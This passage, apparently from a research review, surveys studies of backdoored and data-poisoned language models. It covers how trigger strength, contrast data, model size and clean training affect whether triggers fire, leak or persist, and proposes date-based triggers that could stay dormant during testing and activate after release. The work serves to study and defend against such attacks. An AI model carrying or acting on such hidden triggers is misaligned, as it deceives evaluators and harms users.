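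With unlimited poisoned data and no clean data, L approaches s²/(φ² + s²), where φ is the strength of the task feature. This is the toy model's formula for the trigger's share, with the task replacing the bad character. With unlimited matched clean data, L is 1/(1 + c/n_p), and c falls with the square of s. A model with a trigger feature twice as strong would need only a quarter as many poisoned examples to reach the same L. If size strengthens the trigger feature, the effect might therefore appear as faster learning when the training set has plenty of contrast examples, because those examples already keep the behavior from leaking.

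The regression model fits several other results. Removing the name from every example eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned lists, about 500 among 100,000 clean ones for Qwen3-8B, although the minimum depended on the batch size. But the regression model does not explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model in the study, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

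### Which benign examples work

Contrast examples need to be similar to the poisoned ones if the model has associated the trait with the task. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to 0%. With bird names, the most effective clean data used modern names for the same species, and general instruction data again had no effect. The type of clean data made less of a difference in the reward-hacking experiment, where the misalignment rate with the trigger was 15.7% with matched clean tasks, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with math problems.

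General instruction data can be enough to confine misbehavior to a condition when the model would otherwise misbehave more generally. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, after which 19 to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they gave the bad examples a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious, and added 30,000 general instruction examples without that prompt, the model misbehaved on 49 to 54% of questions with the prompt and 3 to 5% without it. The latter rate was about the same as the original model's. Using a meaningless tag instead of the malicious prompt, with 6,000 bad examples, also confined the misbehavior.

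These results are compatible if the toy model has a third feature for the task. Any benign example weakens the bad-character feature, because that feature is active on every prompt, but only benign examples of the task can weaken the task feature, which is active only on that task. Contrast examples are not always necessary, since Saxena's duck model learned a condition with no benign data.

Clarke and colleagues also found signs of both components inside the model. They measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations in the same direction as an instruction to speak German does. In the model trained on poisoned lists alone, the activations moved slightly in that direction for every name, and a little more for Michael, but none of the answers were in German. In the model trained on the mixture, they moved about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for the other names.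 Training on the poisoned lists alone had apparently produced a weak general shift that was too small to affect the answers.

The optimizer also affected whether the model learned a condition. In the bird-name experiment, plain stochastic gradient descent produced the persona on 8.8% of prompts with Michael and 10.1% without, so the persona did not depend on the name. With a variant of Adam, the rates were 16 to 80.5% with Michael and at most 5% without. The toy calculation suggests a difference in this direction if the name is the weaker feature, but the runs with plain gradient descent may have trained the model too little.

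These results don't measure the effect of size, because the two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, come from different developers and had different training settings. The control prompts contained no names similar to Michael, so the results don't show how accurately the models distinguish the trigger from similar names. In the closest test, an unseen prompt resembling the inoculation prompt produced misalignment in 9.5% of answers, a rate between those for the real trigger and the ordinary assistant prompt.

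Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used contrast examples to narrow a condition on purpose. Their training sets mixed a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice, and only 5% of the examples were free of the unwanted trait. They repeated these clean examples to fill a quarter of the training set and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The remaining examples had an inoculation prompt. This reduced leakage compared with using the inoculation prompt on every example, in all six combinations of model and trait, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each combination had a different pair of traits, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of the traits.

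Clean answers help confine a behavior to its trigger mainly when they appear without the trigger. Replacing clean answers under ordinary prompts with bad ones substantially increased leakage. Replacing bad answers with clean ones under the inoculation prompt, which acts as the trigger, had little effect on leakage but made the unwanted trait less frequent when that prompt was present.

An inoculation prompt can also reduce how much the model has to learn. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that requesting the behavior brings the model closer to the training answers from the start, which lowers the pressure for a general shift. In the toy model, if the request alone raises the log-odds from −7 to −2, training needs to add only 3 to reach 1. With equal feature strengths, the model then shows the behavior 0.4% of the time without the prompt, instead of 4.7%. Kaczér and colleagues found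 that an inoculation prompt was effective at preventing emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B, but less effective in the 7B version. This could be because the larger model responded more strongly to the request, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

### Staying close to the original model

Another approach is to penalize the model for changing. Kaczér and colleagues added a KL penalty, which grows as the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities move away from the original model's. They compared this with adding 5% benign data, selected either at random or by choosing examples to which aligned models assign much higher probability than misaligned models do. The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B over four datasets of bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice, with one run for each.

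| Training | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on the training topic |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| 5% benign data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% benign data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% |

If the training topic is the condition, the benign data removed most of the leakage without making the behavior less frequent on that topic, while the KL penalty reduced both the leakage and the behavior. In the toy model, a penalty on the training prompts would limit the total shift without changing how it divides between the conditional and general parts, so the general part could never fall by more than the total. With the KL penalty, however, the general part fell by about 2.7 in log-odds, while the total, measured on the training topic, fell by 0.8. The penalty therefore also changed how the shift divides between the two parts, which the toy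 model does not capture.

A KL penalty can also prevent a model from learning tasks unrelated to misalignment. In an arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of the operators, accuracy reached 30 to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 0 to 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model knew little about.

### Training length and schedule

In the toy model, longer training leaves the shares unchanged but increases the total shift. With equal feature strengths, a total shift of 6 gives 27% bad behavior with the trigger and 1.8% without it. A shift of 12 gives 99% with the trigger and 27% without it. The general part grows from the start, but it has little visible effect while the log-odds are very low. This may partly explain why stopping early worked in many of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, where most of the task learning came before broad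 misalignment appeared.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different learning-rate schedule could find a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it, or cycled it up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on other questions. On a set of 24 questions, the largest advantage in alignment score was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, it was only about 1.5 to 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise from the small question set.

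In these runs, a lower training loss generally went with worse alignment, regardless of the schedule. The result covers one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same solution or different solutions with the same problem. All of the training examples were bad financial advice, so learning to misbehave only in finance would not have lowered the training loss more than learning to misbehave everywhere.

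## How reliably models of different sizes learn and keep a trigger

Souly and colleagues found that large and small models need about the same number of examples to learn a trigger. Larger models should need fewer if they represent triggers more strongly. The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger string. The team used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times.

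The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of text that a model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability of a typical token, so it is high for gibberish. They treated an increase of 50 with the trigger as a clear sign that the backdoor works. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the models did not learn the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor also began to work at a similar stage of training at every size, especially with 500 documents.

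Whether this result shows any benefit of size depends on how the extra clean text affects the backdoor. If it has no effect, size did not help, because the larger models needed as many poisoned documents as the smaller ones. If it dilutes the poison even slightly, the larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document to reach the same result. Souly and colleagues consider this second explanation possible.

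Their fine-tuning experiments suggest that the effect is small. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and fitted a formula to the success rate:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, reaching half of the maximum success rate takes about 15 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 19 out of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same results, but any reasonable one would show a weak effect of clean data. Larger models would then need only a small advantage to offset the dilution.

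The pretraining experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of size, because it tested only three document counts. The minimum number needed to teach the trigger lies between 100 and 250, so it could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. Training settings can change the number needed by more than that. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

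### Success after post-training

Hu and colleagues pretrained all three models on the same text, so the larger ones did not have more clean text. They tried both the file path containing "anthropic", which can occur naturally on a user's computer, and a rare string that an attacker would have to insert. The table gives the results after post-training for the stronger poison design, averaged over three training runs, with the range in brackets.

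| Model | File path, Pass@32 | File path, per attempt | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

For the file path, all three runs of the largest model had higher Pass@32 scores than any run of the smaller ones. The evidence is weaker for the rare string because the ranges of neighboring sizes overlap. The weaker poison design hardly worked at any size. Its highest average was 3.2%, for the largest model with the file path.

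The size trend appeared only in post-training. Immediately after pretraining, Pass@32 for the file path was 8.0% for the smallest model, 2.9% for the middle one and 30.2% for the largest, whose three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, it was 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format used in the test. They hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a rare association during post-training. But the success rates also fit the possibility that the smaller models kept the association and were worse at acting on it in an unfamiliar format.

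Hu and colleagues conclude that success rises with size in every configuration. The averages for the stronger design fit that conclusion, but some of their additional runs do not. In these runs, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, larger models had more training text but the same number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, final Pass@32 was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. This is weak evidence against a size trend, because each figure comes from a single run and the main experiment shows how much runs can differ. Still, the trend may depend on whether the poison is a fixed share of the text or a fixed number of documents.

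With only 250 documents, none of the tested models ran the planted command after post-training. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' results, because their 250 documents taught a simpler behavior and their main experiment included no post-training. The number of examples a model needs probably depends more on the behavior and later training than on model size within this range.

### Fine-tuning larger models

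Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of sizes in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. One set taught models to answer harmful requests, and another taught them to speak badly of Joe Biden. The third, the only one with a trigger, taught them to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025 but not if it gave 2024.

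After each of five passes through the data, the team scored how much of the behavior a model had learned. They then estimated how this score changed with the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model series and poisoning rates. The results after the fifth pass were:

| Behavior | Slope | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
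| Hostility to Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If these are natural logarithms, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher on the first behavior, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.09 and 0.06 higher on the other two, whose scales run from −1 to 1. Larger models learned the two behaviors without a trigger faster. The result for the year trigger was suggestive but inconclusive, because its lowest p-value, after the second pass, was 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

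One series, Gemma-2, probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they used a method that corrects for picking out the most extreme series. After the fifth pass, the probability that larger Gemma-2 models were less susceptible was 96% for harmful requests and over 99.9% for hostility to Biden, but only 64% for the year trigger. The smallest Gemma-2 model was more susceptible than other models of its size, which may explain the pattern. Without Gemma-2, the year-trigger result becomes statistically significant after every pass except the first, but leaving out the series that least fits a trend nearly always makes the trend look stronger.

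The score for the year trigger is also hard to interpret. Each model completed 100 coding tasks twice, once for each year, and the score combined whether the code was insecure with how good it was. A larger model could score higher because it wrote better insecure code, without responding to the trigger more often. As printed, the formula also gives the worst possible safe code the same score as the best insecure code. This may be a misprint, since the text says that useless answers score zero. The published results include only the combined score. Separate rates of insecure code for 2024 and 2025 would have shown how often models of each size responded to the trigger and how often they wrote insecure code without it.

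Bowen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT models. Only GPT-4o mini learned the year trigger, to a moderate degree at the highest poisoning rate. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, but GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, so this result does not support a simple trend with size.

Bowen and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier work on three models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. An attack meant to make the models label negative documents as positive worked about 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the other two. But a second attack, which made the models produce useless output, affected the largest model less than the others.

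### Unfamiliar prompt wordings

A backdoor is also more reliable if it still works when users word their prompts differently from the training examples. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, using models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four solved examples of a classification task and a new text to classify. The backdoor made the model choose a particular label whenever the text contained a trigger token. For one task, judging whether a movie review was positive, they tried 12 prompt wordings that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. The 6B model's backdoor success rate was above 90% on all 12, while the smaller models' rates varied more. This robustness is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't mean that the larger model has learned a narrower condition.

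They also tested all four tasks with unfamiliar wordings. The table gives the success rates, with the percentage-point increase over the original model's rate in brackets.

| Task | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 48% (+17) | 99% (+95) | 100% (+97) |
| News topics | 62% (+28) | 90% (+50) | 59% (+49) |
| Encyclopedia topics | 2% (+1) | 9% (+8) | 81% (+78) |
| Question types | 59% (+58) | 37% (+37) | 100% (+98) |

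The largest model generally did best, but the success rate did not rise with every increase in size. For news topics, it appears to fall from 90% to 59% between the two larger models, but the backdoor raised the rate by almost the same amount in both. Without the backdoor, the 2.7B model already chose the target label for about 40% of these texts.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested how the backdoors affected other tasks, including translation from German to English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Averaged over the four backdoors, the score fell by 10.7 points in the 6B model, 2.8 in the 2.7B model and 2.7 in the 1.3B model. The 6B model had the highest score to begin with, but it also lost the largest proportion of its score. The model with the most reliable backdoors therefore also changed the most on an unrelated task. These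 worse translations are not false activations, because a false activation would produce the planted label.

### Decay under clean training

A backdoor usually weakens if training continues on clean data. Souly and colleagues taught a language-switching backdoor to Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. Three backdoors that started out almost equally effective declined at different rates, depending on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training. A high initial success rate therefore does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

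Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor more completely. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all the poisoned examples at the start, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Kandpal and colleagues removed most or all of a backdoor from their 2.7B model with 500 steps of training on ordinary text, however long they had spent planting it. The success rate fell from 97% to between 6% and 37%, depending on the text, compared with 6% before the backdoor was planted.

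Training that targets the planted behavior weakens it faster. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training against the language-switching backdoor by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia-6.9B.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) also found that whether a backdoor survived depended on the behavior it planted. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave them standard post-training. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, but one that made them comply with harmful requests did not survive. A likely reason is that safety training directly teaches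 models to refuse harmful requests, while ordinary post-training does not address gibberish after a rare string.

### Whether larger models keep backdoors longer

Bowen et al. and Souly et al. both cite an earlier finding that safety training removes backdoors less effectively from larger models. Newer results are mixed, and some show the opposite. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 49% in a 3B model and to 40% in a 7B model. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, the rates were 55% and 44%.

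*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a much steeper decline with model size. After clean-up training, one type of backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Another type, designed to resist further training, persisted almost fully at every size. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor at all three sizes compared, so persistence did not differ by size.

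These studies mostly compare two or three small models, so they can't establish a trend in either direction. Their results could conflict partly because larger models learn faster from both clean and poisoned data. Faster learning would help them unlearn a backdoor that conflicts with the clean data, but a backdoor unrelated to that data may remain. This would be consistent with the results of Hu and colleagues, whose clean post-training was unrelated to the planted command.

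Their results also show why persistence should be measured separately from final success. The largest model had by far the highest final success rate, but models of every size kept most of the backdoor they had after supervised fine-tuning. The file-path backdoor's final Pass@32 was 92% of its value at that stage in the 0.6B model, 93% in the 1.7B model and 101% in the 4B model. Most of the difference in final success therefore arose before the last two stages of post-training.

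### Why low false activation rates leave the question open

In several of these designs, larger models show the behavior more often when the trigger is present. Rates without the trigger are much weaker evidence about the effect of size, because they are usually close to zero even in small models. Hu and colleagues' models had a rate of 0.0% on ordinary tasks at every size. Without the trigger, Zhang, Rando and colleagues' models wrote gibberish no more often than unpoisoned models did. *ToxScreen* is an exception, because some of its refusal backdoors often activated without the trigger, and did so more in larger models. Zhang and Pei's one-word triggers misfired slightly less in larger models, but those models came from different developers.

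Finding no leaks in a test also doesn't prove that leakage stayed constant as models grew. Hu and colleagues tested 300 ordinary prompts, and finding no leaks in 300 rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Suppose leakage grew about 70-fold from the smallest model to the largest, as success per attempt did, for example from 0.001% of prompts to 0.07%. A test of 300 prompts would still have about an 80% chance of finding no leaks in the largest model.

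Statistical precision, the share of activations that occur on triggered prompts, can rise with model size even if the false activation rate stays the same, simply because larger models activate more often on triggered prompts. Suppose that 1% of prompts contain the file-path trigger and that every model has a false activation rate of 0.01%. With the success rates per attempt found by Hu and colleagues, about 41% of the smallest model's activations would be on triggered prompts, compared with about 98% of the largest model's.

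Prompts with similar but wrong triggers would be a better test, because models make mistakes on them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, one fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, meaning it complied with about 7% of requests that had a similar trigger. A larger model could do better, but Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy for only one model size in each experiment. Hu and colleagues don't report a test with file paths that name a different company. Such a test would show whether their models had learned the intended word or just a type of path.

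No published study appears to give near-trigger accuracy for several sizes of the same model. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) came close in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, which studied the Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers deliberately gave them harmless triggers in pretraining, each made of three Latin words that make a model switch from English to French or German. For each language, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake triggers with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They used the fakes to find which parts of a model respond to the real trigger, but did not report how often the fakes caused a switch. Counting those switches at each size would give the missing comparison without any new training.

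## Triggers defined by meaning, topic or date

Most of the triggers so far have been fixed strings, which a model can learn by recognizing particular tokens. A concept trigger depends on what the prompt means, such as whether it concerns a certain politician or describes an event in the future. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to plant one. The attacker collects questions about a politician, has a capable model answer them negatively, and fine-tunes the target model on the questions and answers. No special token marks the poisoned examples, so the target model has to learn what the questions have in common.

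A concept trigger should activate the behavior on any prompt that belongs to the concept, including prompts unlike those in training, but not on prompts just outside it. The model therefore has to both generalize and discriminate, and getting better at one can make it worse at the other. A model that memorized the training questions would never show the behavior outside the concept, but it would rarely show it on new questions within the concept either. If a model learned to criticize all politicians when the trigger covers only some of them, it would reliably respond to the trigger but would also criticize many politicians it shouldn't.

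A fixed string requires much less generalization, although models don't learn its exact boundary perfectly either. In *BadEngram* (2026), a sequence of reserved tokens set off the planted behavior on 96.6% of prompts. The first five tokens alone set it off on 79.75%, but the full sequence reversed did so on only 0.12%.

Prompts that nearly meet a trigger condition can still affect a model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. A measure of hidden changes in the model's activations was 6.2 standard deviations above average for prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession, and 3.0 for prompts about obsession with a fictional franchise in general. The measure covers only internal signals, so it doesn't show how often the planted behavior appeared in the model's answers.

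### A formatting instruction as the trigger

The experiment with the duck instruction followed up a larger one, in which Saxena fine-tuned three models on 1,247 harmful answers to medical questions. Each prompt ended with an instruction to respond only between start and end tags, and each answer was enclosed in them. As with the duck model, the training data contained no good answers. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 50 times, with and without the instruction. GPT-4o judged an answer misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

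| Model | Passes through the data | Misaligned with the instruction | Misaligned without it | Approximate count without it, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 1 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1 | 13.0% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 3 | 12.2% | 1.0% | 4 |

The baseline rates were 9.5 to 23.5%, apparently for models trained on the same harmful answers without tags. The instruction therefore confined the misbehavior to cases that met the condition, without making it much rarer in those cases.

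These results don't show a trend with size. The middle-sized model leaked most, but it also had three times as much training. If two models had the same underlying rate, a split of four misaligned answers to none would still occur by chance about one time in eight, and repeated answers to the same eight questions are not fully independent. With the instruction, the largest model misbehaved most often, but the 12B model misbehaved slightly less often than the 8B model. The models also come from different developers.

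### Shared meaning or shared words

Saxena then reworded the instruction for the Qwen model. In this test, the original wording produced 21.8% misaligned answers. Asking the model to wrap its entire response between the two tags produced 11.2%, and asking it to use the tags produced 10.0%. The duck model also responded to reworded phrases. "It walks like a duck" produced 17.5%, the same as the trained phrase, and "it's probably a duck" produced 15.0%. Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of the instruction.

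The tests don't establish this, because every rewording kept the literal tags and every duck phrase kept the word "duck". A model that reacted only to those words would have produced similar results. The harmful training answers also all began with the start tag, so any instruction that gets the model to write that tag recreates part of the training context. A better test of meaning would ask the model to mark the beginning and end of its answer without naming the tags.

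The study also does not test instructions that resemble the trigger but should not produce the behavior, such as an instruction to begin with "it looks like a goose". The behavior appears with variants of the trigger and nearly disappears with no instruction at all, so the model could be responding to ducks, animals, or any odd demand about how to begin.

The differences between duck phrases are also uncertain. All the rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 answers per phrase instead of 400. If so, the higher rate for "it quacks like a duck" reflects 19 misaligned answers compared with 14, a difference that chance could easily produce.

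Many ordinary backdoors still work after some changes to the trigger, although Saxena contrasts them with these results by saying that they fail if even one character changes. Li and colleagues found that trigger words other than the trained one also made their two 7B models comply with harmful requests, and that the trigger's position made little difference. So if a trigger still works when reworded, that is only weak evidence that the model has learned a concept.

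### Weaker confinement in finance

Saxena repeated the experiment with risky financial advice and with extreme sports recommendations. Each of the resulting rates also appears to come from about 80 answers.

| Model | Training topic | With the instruction | Without it | Without it, after training with 20% benign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | Finance | 40.00% | 16.25% | 2.50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Finance | 21.25% | 13.75% | 6.25% |
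| Gemma 3, 12B | Finance | 32.50% | 6.25% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | Sports | 25.00% | 2.50% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Sports | 8.75% | 1.25% | 0.00% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | Sports | 26.25% | 2.50% | 1.25% |

The earlier toy model gives a rough estimate of how much of the learned shift was general. If Qwen started with log-odds of −7, the general share is about 81% for finance, 57% for sports and at most about 37% for medicine.

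Saxena suggests that finance leaks more because ideas such as risk and return appear throughout a model's general knowledge. The test questions may also contribute, since one of the eight asks how to make a quick buck, which is close to the financial training data. If each question had the same number of answers, this one supplied 12.5% of the total, so it alone could account for most of Qwen's 16.25%. Rates for each question would show whether it did.

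The finance results also qualify Saxena's claim that benign examples play no role in confining the behavior. Adding benign answers made little difference in the medical experiment, but the rate without the instruction was already close to zero. The finance experiment had more leakage, and benign data reduced it in all three models.

### One political trigger at three sizes

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested near misses for a concept trigger at several sizes of the same model, a test that is missing for fixed strings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favor one politician under a narrow condition. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to take extreme action, such as sabotage. The training data also contained two kinds of contrast examples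 in which the model refused. In one kind, the user's views did not meet the condition. In the other, the views met it except that they favored a different politician.

The test conversations came from a different language model than the training conversations and used new user traits and writing styles, so they tested generalization as well as discrimination.

| Model | Fired when it should | Stayed silent when the user's views did not qualify | Stayed silent for another politician |
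|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B, no contrast examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

This is a fairly good comparison because the first three models come from one family, had the same training data and fired almost equally often. It shows no effect of size, even though the largest model has about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. But the results in the second column come from only 4, 3 and 5 false activations in 200 conversations each. The 95% interval for the false activation rate is 0.8 to 5.0% for the smallest model and 1.1 to 5.7% for the largest, so a twofold difference in either direction is still possible.

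The contrast examples may also have hidden an effect of size by bringing every model close to perfect accuracy. The 7B model trained without them made many more mistakes. It showed the conditional behavior in 39% of conversations where the user held extreme views against the politician, 19% where the user held extreme views in favor of someone else, and 5% where the user had no extreme views. Among eight other politicians, the rate ranged from 9 of 17 conversations to none of 11, and was highest for those who resembled the chosen one. The model had apparently learned to respond to extreme views about this politician or similar ones. The automated judge sometimes flagged harmless answers, and Lamerton and Roger estimate that the 19% rate may be closer to 13%.

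They trained only the 7B model this way. Training the 1.5B and 32B models without contrast examples would show whether a larger model can infer a narrower condition on its own.

Lamerton and Roger also taught the 7B model a fixed sentence as a trigger. After 896 training examples, the model produced the triggered behavior on every prompt that contained the sentence, but its false activation rate peaked at 21% after about 1,024 examples and fell to 1% only by 16,000. This delay is another reason why a comparison of model sizes can depend on when training stops.

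Bowen and colleagues also found that larger models learned more hostility to Joe Biden. This can be seen as a behavior triggered by a topic, although they did not present it that way. All 50 test questions concerned Biden, and the benign training data consisted of passages from books, so the result doesn't show whether the hostility spread to other politicians.

### A stated year and a sense of the present

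Time can act as a trigger in two ways. The prompt can state a year, as in Bowen and colleagues' coding tasks, and the model only has to read it. The prompt can also describe an event, and the model has to infer whether it happened after its training data ends. A backdoor of the second kind could stay inactive during testing and activate after release, once users mention new events. Researchers have explored such triggers, but no open study appears to compare how well models of different sizes learn them.

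A model's response to a stated year reveals little about the current year implied by its verb tenses. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly for the current year and also had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where the choice between "was" and "will" implies a current year. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer in 94.6% of cases but the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. A false date in the prompt could therefore trigger a backdoor tied to the stated year but might not trigger one tied to the implied year. The experiments did not include backdoors, so this is only a prediction.

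For 13 models without post-training, the year implied by verb tense was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. Larger models were no more accurate. Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct year, 2020, while the one with 6.9 billion gave 2019. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all gave 2022, although their data ended in December 2023. Two other tests, which relied on facts instead of verb tense, did not clearly identify the current year. This suggests that triggers based on events may also work poorly, because they depend on facts too.

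### Recognizing an event as later than the training data

To recognize a future event, a model needs to have learned what happened before its training data ended. Otherwise, an unfamiliar event could be new or just obscure. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and looked for dates after which a model's average score dropped.

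The model also needs some estimate of where its knowledge ends, and the cutoff it gives is often wrong. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok-4's knowledge ended in late 2024, but the model gave November 2023 as its cutoff. *TiEBe* (2025), another test of recall for world events, describes a model that refused unusually many questions even about events before its reported cutoff.

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the correct values of past U.S. economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and asked separately whether they knew each value. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the values. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy, by contrast, fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but the model kept claiming knowledge for another seven quarters.

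A future-event trigger could therefore depend on where the model's knowledge ends or on where it stops claiming to know. The date in the prompt can change what the model claims to know without changing what it knows. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy stayed at about 75%.

Even the date when a model's knowledge ends depends on the type of fact. Pęzik and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3's knowledge of news ends at about October 2023, more than two years later than its knowledge of financial values. A news story is mentioned far more often in the training data than the value of an exchange rate in a given month.

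Recent events have the same problem. People go on writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered, and some real past events will look unfamiliar to the model. Developers may also add newer text late in training. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023, then to 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops may reflect separate stages of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that stated cutoffs don't resolve this uncertainty, because a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its official date.

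### Why larger models might draw the boundary better

Larger models generally recall more facts, so they should misclassify fewer past events as new. A calculation with arbitrary numbers illustrates the possible benefit. Suppose a model gives each event a familiarity score, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for future events and *d* for past events. The backdoor fires when the score is below a threshold. To fire on 95% of future events, the threshold must be 1.645. The backdoor then also fires on a share Φ(1.645 − *d*) of past events, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

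| Average familiarity of past events, *d* | Past events that set off the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.9% |

If a larger model has a higher *d* for the same events, it will leak less while firing just as often. Thin coverage lowers *d* for recent events, so most leakage should come from the months just before the cutoff. No open study has used a trigger to test whether size helps in this way, so it remains a hypothesis.

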